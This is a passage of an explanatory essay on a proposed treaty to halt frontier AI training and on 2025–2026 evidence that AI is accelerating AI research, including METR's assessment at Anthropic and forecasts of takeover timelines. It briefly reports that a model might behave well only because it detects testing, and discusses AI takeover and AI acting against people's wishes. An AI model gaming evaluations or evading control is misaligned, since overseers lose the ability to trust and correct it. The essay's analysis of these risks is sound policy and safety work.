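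START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, shows that rivals with little trust can accept intrusive inspections. Each had to retire more than 4,000 warheads. They shared data from missile tests, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Each side could still deploy up to 6,000 warheads, so hiding a few dozen would have changed little. A small hidden AI project could matter much more if it achieved a breakthrough.

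The Chemical Weapons Convention is the model for the short-notice inspections. It shows that governments can inspect private companies, which own most AI chips. But no member used its right to demand a short-notice inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little experience to learn from. A single council member can stop an inspection under the team's AI agreement, while stopping one under the convention takes a three-quarters vote of its council.

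AI is also harder to control than warheads in some ways. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them onto a few drives, and the agreement would leave chips running because they have many profitable uses. If the United States or China took back control of a monitored site with 100,000 H100s, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. The other members would have to notice, agree on a response and act within that time.

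Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and shut down the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. They chose monitoring as a compromise. Someone as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky might well think the longer warning is worth losing those benefits.

AI is in one way easier to control than nuclear weapons were, because no country has a superintelligence yet. The United States and the Soviet Union had to limit weapons they already relied on. The team cites a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people as an example of a ban that kept a new weapon out of use. But armies had other ways to fight, and governments expect far more from advanced AI than they did from blinding lasers.

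### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The agreement therefore has to restrain even countries that never sign it.

In a post on this problem, MIRI argues that not every country has to join. The United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands control most of the AI chip supply chain, and the leading makers of high-speed memory are South Korean and American. Countries outside the coalition could not buy new AI chips from it, and their old ones would wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power, and the poorer ones would also get technical and financial help. Countries that refused to join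 could face sanctions and bans on the sale of their AI services.

This is a good answer for most countries, which cannot make advanced chips themselves, but a poor one if China refuses, because China is building its own supply chain and has many of the world's best AI researchers. The coalition needs both of the countries that are racing hardest, even if some others stay out.

Researchers might also move to a country outside the treaty. MIRI proposes that member countries arrest people who do dangerous research abroad, discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-member countries, and offer them other work. It thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to make up for the shortage. That is plausible if progress stays gradual, but a single large breakthrough could make it take much less time.

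Members of the treaty would need permission to sell non-members any chip made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, including the processors in phones and laptops. A poor country with no AI programme could lose access to ordinary electronics because its government did not want foreign inspectors.

Members could leave with 12 months' notice, but they would first have to give up or destroy their large clusters and chip-making equipment. The coalition could pressure a small country into doing this but could hardly force the United States or China, which might keep the chips and restart training. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving harder, such as a kill switch that would let the two countries shut down each other's clusters. Neither government is likely to accept one unless it is very worried about superintelligence.

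### When members could use force

The force clause is the treaty version of Yudkowsky's airstrike passage. If there is credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the coalition is trying to build a superintelligence, a member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They must limit harm to civilians, say publicly what would make them stop, and not occupy territory permanently.

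According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement is meant to prevent war by giving frightened governments other options. A country that suspected a rival of building a superintelligence could look at chip registers, ask for an explanation within five days and request an inspection, where it might otherwise attack on a guess. Abecassis compares the coalition to a defensive military alliance and gives examples of former enemies who joined forces against a common threat.

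The inspections could prevent some wars that would start from mistaken suspicion. But the force clause lets a member attack without the council's prior approval. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and since it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. The majority vote in the website draft would at least make such a finding possible.

The definitions add to the danger because both drafts presume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to create a superintelligence. A company could therefore become a military target by spending a million dollars on a model weaker than many that people already use. Any force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing in such a case, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it met those conditions.

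Only members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. The drafts also rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many governments would not accept that training an AI model is an armed attack, or that another country may bomb a data centre before anyone has used the model to do harm.

Scher and colleagues cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. It included sanctions, the Stuxnet computer virus and, in June 2025, Israeli and American airstrikes. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, still retaliated with missiles. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and faced sanctions but no airstrikes. These cases suggest that governments will use force against weaker countries but hesitate when retaliation could be devastating. The threat of force may therefore deter a small country from building a superintelligence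 but do little to stop nuclear powers, which include the countries best able to build it.

### Ordinary users and the concentration of power

Most people would notice little at first, because they could keep their computers and go on using existing AI services. MIRI says the limit of sixteen H100s is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, and that one H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PCs. On those figures, between 48 and 160 gaming computers in one building could exceed the limit. The definition of an AI chip includes hardware that people can adapt for AI, so a game studio or a large internet café might have to register unless the final rules exempted it.

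The larger drawback is that people would go without the progress that better models could bring. New general models would stay below the limit for as long as the halt lasted, possibly for decades. Someone who expects better models to cure diseases within a few years would think that people would die because of the halt. A halt could still be justified, but that would depend heavily on the probability of disaster. Few people would think it worthwhile if the risk were one in a million, while MIRI considers even a 10 percent risk plainly unacceptable.

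The agreement would also give governments new powers to track researchers, decide what scientists may publish, and control who can use large amounts of computing power, and governments could abuse these powers. The United States and China could amend the agreement for all the other members, whereas the website draft would let any member block an amendment.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues would limit abuse of the agreement with narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control.

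Their comparison assumes that somebody aligns a superintelligence, but MIRI expects that continuing AI development would usually lead to extinction rather than dictatorship. The reply is more persuasive to people who are optimistic about alignment but worried about who would control a superintelligence. But they still have to trust two governments with far-reaching powers over computing, one of them a one-party state with extensive censorship.

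### Waiting for evidence of danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, would let development continue until AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, and members would then have to pause. MIRI's agreement would instead ban training above the limit from the start, and no one could resume it until the United States and China both agreed.

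A government that doubts the danger could accept the conditional treaty much more easily than MIRI's agreement. It would keep the benefits of new models and lose little if the institutes never found a serious threat. Under MIRI's agreement, it would have to give up those benefits immediately to prevent a danger it might not believe in.

The institutes might not recognise the danger in time. Even if they caught nine dangerous models out of ten, Yudkowsky thinks the one they missed would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A model might also behave well only because it had detected that it was being tested. The institutes would face the most pressure to approve the most capable and valuable models.

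Scher and colleagues give two further reasons not to wait. Chips keep spreading, and governments may start building secret data centres once they understand what is at stake. And after someone has trained a dangerous model, controlling training is no longer enough, because every copy of it is a potential threat.

These are good reasons to prepare early, but they do not show that governments must begin with a full halt. A conditional pause would need many of the same tools, because nobody can enforce a pause without knowing where the chips are. The team itself describes a gradual route, in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange information about their data centres, give notice of large training runs and test inspection methods together before agreeing on limits.

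The website draft advises against smaller steps that merely keep the option of a halt open. According to the draft, the situation is already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. Whether a conditional treaty would be a useful step towards a halt depends largely on what it required before any pause. If members registered their chips and admitted inspectors from the start, they could stop quickly when the institutes raised the alarm. If they only agreed to test new models, they would still have to find the chips after the alarm, when a dangerous model would already exist.

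## 2025 and 2026: measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

Governments would need years to register chips, train inspectors and agree on limits, and AI could become much better at AI research in that time. How much better depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which Yudkowsky could not estimate in 2013. By 2025 economists had begun to estimate them for AI software. In 2026 outsiders got a chance to measure how much AI was already speeding up research at a leading company.

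### The returns to software research

AI software improves when developers find a way to reach the same level of ability with less compute. If a new training method needs half as much, software efficiency has doubled. Economists use r for the number of such doublings researchers get each time they double the total research done so far. If r is 1.2, doubling the total research multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. This r differs from the ratio r in Good's argument.

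Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling is harder to find and takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take if the first took three months.

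| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months |

Growth keeps accelerating if r stays above 1, which corresponds to a = 1 in the earlier threshold model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

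The middle value is just above the threshold, but the range covers nearly every outcome people have argued about since 2008. The estimates also come from a period when human researchers, their tools and their computing budgets all grew at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Whether more researchers help without more chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so their work requires computing power as well as labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether extra labour can make up for scarce compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, it largely could. In a second model, experiments had to grow along with the largest AI systems to stay useful, and extra labour achieved little without more compute. With data from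 only four companies, they could not determine which model was right.

How much extra labour speeds up research depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for compute. Suppose the two count equally and the compute for experiments stays fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a common one in economics, research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the research, and no amount of labour can more than double research output.

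Even the milder Cobb-Douglas case makes a runaway harder. When software efficiency doubles, research speeds up by only the square root of two. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so a runaway requires r above 2 instead of 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the one before. However, an estimate of r that already allows for scarce compute doesn't need this correction. Companies also keep buying more chips.

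### What individual researchers gain

In the first careful measurement, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20 percent slower. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, ran the experiment between February and June 2025.

METR began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why its results were unreliable. More and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably those who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not properly measure the time spent on each task when one person ran several AI agents at once.

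METR (2026) surveyed people about the gains directly. They typically answered that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question, and had tripled their speed. On one wording, people put the multiple for value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR saw some reasons to suspect that these answers were too high.

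Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa at METR estimated what the eightfold figure implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and found a gain of more than twofold in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, his assumption is false and the gain could be less than twofold.

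A claim that AI makes researchers four times as productive can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which a company with a fourfold speed-up would be just as happy to give up AI if its employees did everything at work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In April 2026, its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

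### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then measured the progress of the AI models themselves. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

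Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

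METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It thought factors other than AI had probably helped to start it in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR also found that AI on its own could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic had seen early signs that this might change soon.

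According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said it withheld information that could speed up other developers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, and one member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic.

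The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was less surprised because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators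 implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A conditional treaty would depend on judgements like this one. If a twofold speedup triggers a pause, and plausible estimates range from 1.3 to 3, whoever decides will have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

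### Other explanations for the doubling

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation than AI feedback: Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same change in training methods that OpenAI made earlier. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and its scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

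Public data fit this account well. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's team saw internal evidence that led them to credit AI with most of the current speed, so their judgement deserves some weight. But outsiders can't tell how well that evidence addresses nostalgebraist's objection.

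The scores might also have jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Mowshowitz says that this reading is defensible based on public models alone, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the data well, which would still be a real acceleration, though a smaller one.

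Later scores will help decide between these accounts, because a better training method might leave Anthropic at a new, steady pace, while growing help from AI should keep raising that pace. In early December Anthropic mentioned an internal model that scored 186.3, and Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compared this with 179.4 for the best public model. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, Anthropic gains about 29 points a year, so the gap is about three months of progress. A commenter calculated that the new score was on the existing trend. One model is very little evidence, but its score gives no sign that the pace has risen again.

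### A second signal from OpenAI

Another measure of progress is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The loss is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards.

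The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same part of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

That looks much more like an explosion than a doubling does, but there is an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If human researchers had built up a backlog of improvements, the loss would fall quickly when OpenAI used them, whether or not AI had helped. A backlog can be used only once, so if this explanation is right, the fast stretch should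 soon end.

The faster fall in loss also has no matching speedup in the broader indexes of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's possible explanation that models also differ in how much they gain from writing out longer answers. A model can improve a great deal this way with little change in its loss.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He has also said that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models while barely changing their loss. Loss can therefore fall suddenly while ability improves steadily, or fall steadily while ability improves suddenly.

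### Cotra's calculation

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report comparing AI with the brain and now works at METR, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the Anthropic assessment, though she did not work on it and had not seen the redacted evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

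She starts with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose software efficiency used to grow at a rate s and training compute at a rate c, so that effective compute grew at s + c. If the total rate doubles while c stays the same, the new rate for software is

2(s + c) − c = 2s + c.

If s and c were equal, software now improves three times as fast as before. If s was twice c, it improves 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. This step assumes that if the index gains twice as many points a year, effective compute is growing twice as fast.

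She then estimates how much extra labour it would take to make research 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute. She assumes the Cobb-Douglas model with labour and experiments equally important, so research output rises with the square root of labour, and the speed-up would require 4 to 9 times as much labour. If labour instead counted for two thirds of research output, the range would be about 3 to 5 times, and if it counted for one third, 8 to 27 times. If Anthropic's compute for experiments had also grown faster than before, AI would have had to contribute less.

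In her last step, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. She thinks the boost may need to be about tenfold after several months of this, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. It is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally, though the surveys and coding counts are good reason to treat such reports with caution.

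Tenfold here has Redwood's strict sense, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. In April, Redwood's author had thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely. The estimate depends heavily on the first number. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found when it included all developers, the same steps give software progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labour about 2.6 to 3.2 times as productive, before the final adjustment. These lower figures fit better with what people had observed earlier in the year.

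### The extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

A simplified version, which is not Cotra's own model, shows how the time can be so short. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and each further year's worth of old progress doubles the pace again. The next year's worth takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and

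6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

This is Yudkowsky's sum from 1996 with a different starting point, and it has the same weakness of assuming that every round of progress brings the same proportional speed-up. If each round raised the pace by 20 percent instead of doubling it, the sum would come to three years. If the speed-up shrank quickly enough from round to round, the sum would have no limit and progress would never run away.

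Cotra has much better evidence than Yudkowsky had in 1996, since researchers have now observed at least part of the feedback. But METR's figure of 1.9 describes a single faster straight-line trend after October 2025. It does not show the pace doubling repeatedly, as the extrapolation requires, though the data cover only about a year and are too noisy to rule that out.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks. The observed speed-up may be some evidence against the most severe bottleneck. If Cotra's estimate is right and AI has made software research 2.5 times as fast by adding labour alone, then a shortage of experiments cannot be capping the gain at twofold, as it did in the harsher example above.

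### Checkable tasks and real research

METR also measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long each task takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. On new and harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

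At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year. If a model can do 27-hour tasks today, its successor a year from now could do 270-hour tasks, or nearly seven working weeks of work. Models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

Results are weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks too, but from a lower level.

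One reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check an answer at once. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about it. As long as people have to choose the direction, that work limits how much faster a whole project can go, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described.

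In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts drawn from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The forecast length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

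The comparison seriously weakens the case for reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace a researcher for three days. It is less of a problem for the claim that AI is speeding up research. If the horizon is 33 times shorter but still doubles every 3.6 months, full automation would be delayed by only about 18 months. The slower growth inside OpenAI matters more, because it suggests that real research may not follow METR's trend at all.

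### Does the pace of organisations matter?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but argue that the pace of human and organisational change limits its effects more than the pace of AI progress does. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

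This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will speed up as fast as AI's test scores improve. A hospital may take years to change its procedures, however good the software is. But AI laboratories are among the organisations with the fewest obstacles to using AI. Their staff build the tools, know how to use them and don't need a regulator's approval to let an agent write code. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not slow the feedback inside a laboratory very much.

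Slow adoption also would not protect people from the danger Yudkowsky describes. An AI that acts against people's wishes would not have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger if a dangerous AI would need cooperation from many people, or long experiments in the physical world, before it could do anything decisive. It would then face some of the same delays as everyone else.

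### How this compares with Yudkowsky's forecast

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to level off or to improve sharply within weeks or even hours, and he thought a moderate rate of improvement was unlikely. So far the rate has been moderate. The pace of progress at one company roughly doubled over about a year, while people still chose the research and made the most important contributions. This is closer to the gradual takeoff that Christiano expected.

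No single project has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, either. OpenAI sped up first, and its models led for a time. Anthropic then sped up and took the lead. Its best internal model in December was about three months ahead of its best public one. That is a large advantage for most industries, but much smaller than the one Yudkowsky thought a single project might gain.

However, his forecast was mainly about what happens once AI can do the research by itself, which nobody has achieved yet. The value of r cannot be inferred from the acceleration so far, because handing work over to AI speeds up research even if r is well below 1. In the Cobb-Douglas model, raising labour tenfold makes research 3.2 times as fast whatever r is. The value of r determines whether the pace keeps rising after the handover or starts to fade.

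Early progress after the handover might not settle the question either. At r = 1.2, the second doubling takes only 11 percent less time than the first, which would be hard to detect with an index where reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A runaway could go through several doublings before the measurements clearly showed it. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that people who wait for a clear sign may wait too long.

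A fading process could still be very fast at first. Scher and colleagues assumed that better algorithms improve efficiency about threefold a year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months. If research has become 2.5 times as fast, as Cotra's calculation suggests, a doubling now takes about three months. From that starting rate, a year of fully automated research would raise software efficiency about 32-fold at r = 1.2 and nearly tenfold at r = 0.8. Developers would have to test and correct their models during either increase, even though there is no intelligence explosion at r = 0.8.

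## 2026: how much time is left, and who supports a halt

People who want governments to halt frontier training have two reasons to hurry. Superintelligence may arrive within a few years, before governments could negotiate an agreement and train inspectors. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so a ban becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. The second reason doesn't depend on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, which could easily be wrong.

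### Forecasts after METR's assessment

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

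In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for when AI could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change by August. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

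METR's figures surprised the AI Futures Project. The group calculates that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, about five months before the same speedup occurs in *AI 2027*, its own scenario of very rapid progress. Even in its most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent. The group then used several methods to estimate when AI could take over the research.

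| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| The recent rate of progress, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's growing effect on software research, measured against test scores | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | late 2027 |
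| Productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

These dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because the methods share much of their data, and a good deal of it comes from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of only 1.3. When a measurement is very unlikely under the model, the model may be wrong, as the group concludes, or the measurement may be too high. The group had not worked out what was wrong with its model when it published the new dates.

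In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. He concludes that if a leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. He thinks most non-technical people working on AI safety are pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He wants them to press the AI companies to slow down without government involvement, or to lobby California for a law or an executive order. He would lobby Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. His recommendations for the coming year do not include a treaty.

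Paul Christiano's warning is the most striking because he had defended a gradual takeoff for years. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he said in a podcast that month that a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and that he asked for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano defined a slow takeoff by a four-year doubling of world output. That doubling has not begun, so a takeover within three years would come before it could finish. The world economy might then look fairly normal until near the end, as Yudkowsky had predicted in their debate.

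Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks it possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year, and he worries that some forecasters are overreacting. He wants plans that would work whether the crucial events came in 2027 or later. A campaign that spent all its money and political support on the next twelve months would fail if those events came later.

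Others think the danger is much further off. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson denied in September, in *AI will not "launch" again* (2026), that AI would "launch" within six months. She thinks elections, climate change and extreme inequality deserve the attention instead, and suggests that a kind of superintelligence has been growing since people invented writing. Her six months end in March 2027, so her prediction could hold even if the AI Futures Project is right about the year.

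Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, so the record does not support dismissing short timelines as exaggeration. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts and Todd himself also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These forecasts concerned abilities that now exist, so their record is only weak evidence about superintelligence.

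MIRI's case for hurrying does not depend on superintelligence arriving in 2027. In August 2025 MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would have been only moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If the risk were the same every year, a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years would mean about a 7 percent chance each year. Anyone who believed that would want an immediate halt, even if 2027 passed without incident.

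### Why a ban gets harder to enforce

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every eight months. This is close to the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assumed when they wrote the draft treaty. A hundredfold reduction takes between six and seven halvings, so a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. If AI doubled the pace of research, the same reduction would take a little over two years.

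For a thousand H100s hidden in a warehouse, that is the difference between eight years of work and 29 days.

A halt also becomes harder the longer governments take to decide. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model halves every eight months, it falls to an eighth of its starting level during a two-year delay, or to one sixty-fourth if the pace is twice as fast. A lower starting limit would make up for this but be harder to enforce, and governments cannot take back methods that researchers have already published.

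The same thing could happen during a halt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. Any compute that inspectors miss therefore becomes more powerful over time, at least for people with the latest methods. He thinks this could greatly shorten the life of an agreement between countries that do not trust each other.

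How much algorithmic progress would shorten that time depends on whether the research continues. The eight-month figure comes from a period when thousands of people shared their results and tested ideas on huge clusters. If a halt limited only training runs, much of that work might continue, and four and a half years would be a reasonable guess. Progress should be much slower under the MIRI team's draft, which also restricts research. This is a strong practical reason for the draft's most intrusive rules, and a reason to doubt any proposal that covers chips but not algorithmic research.

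### "One Year Closer"

On 16 September 2026, a year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares published a post with Duncan Sabien titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They celebrate "still being alive and fighting" and offer a thousand free copies of the book. They also recall that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January.

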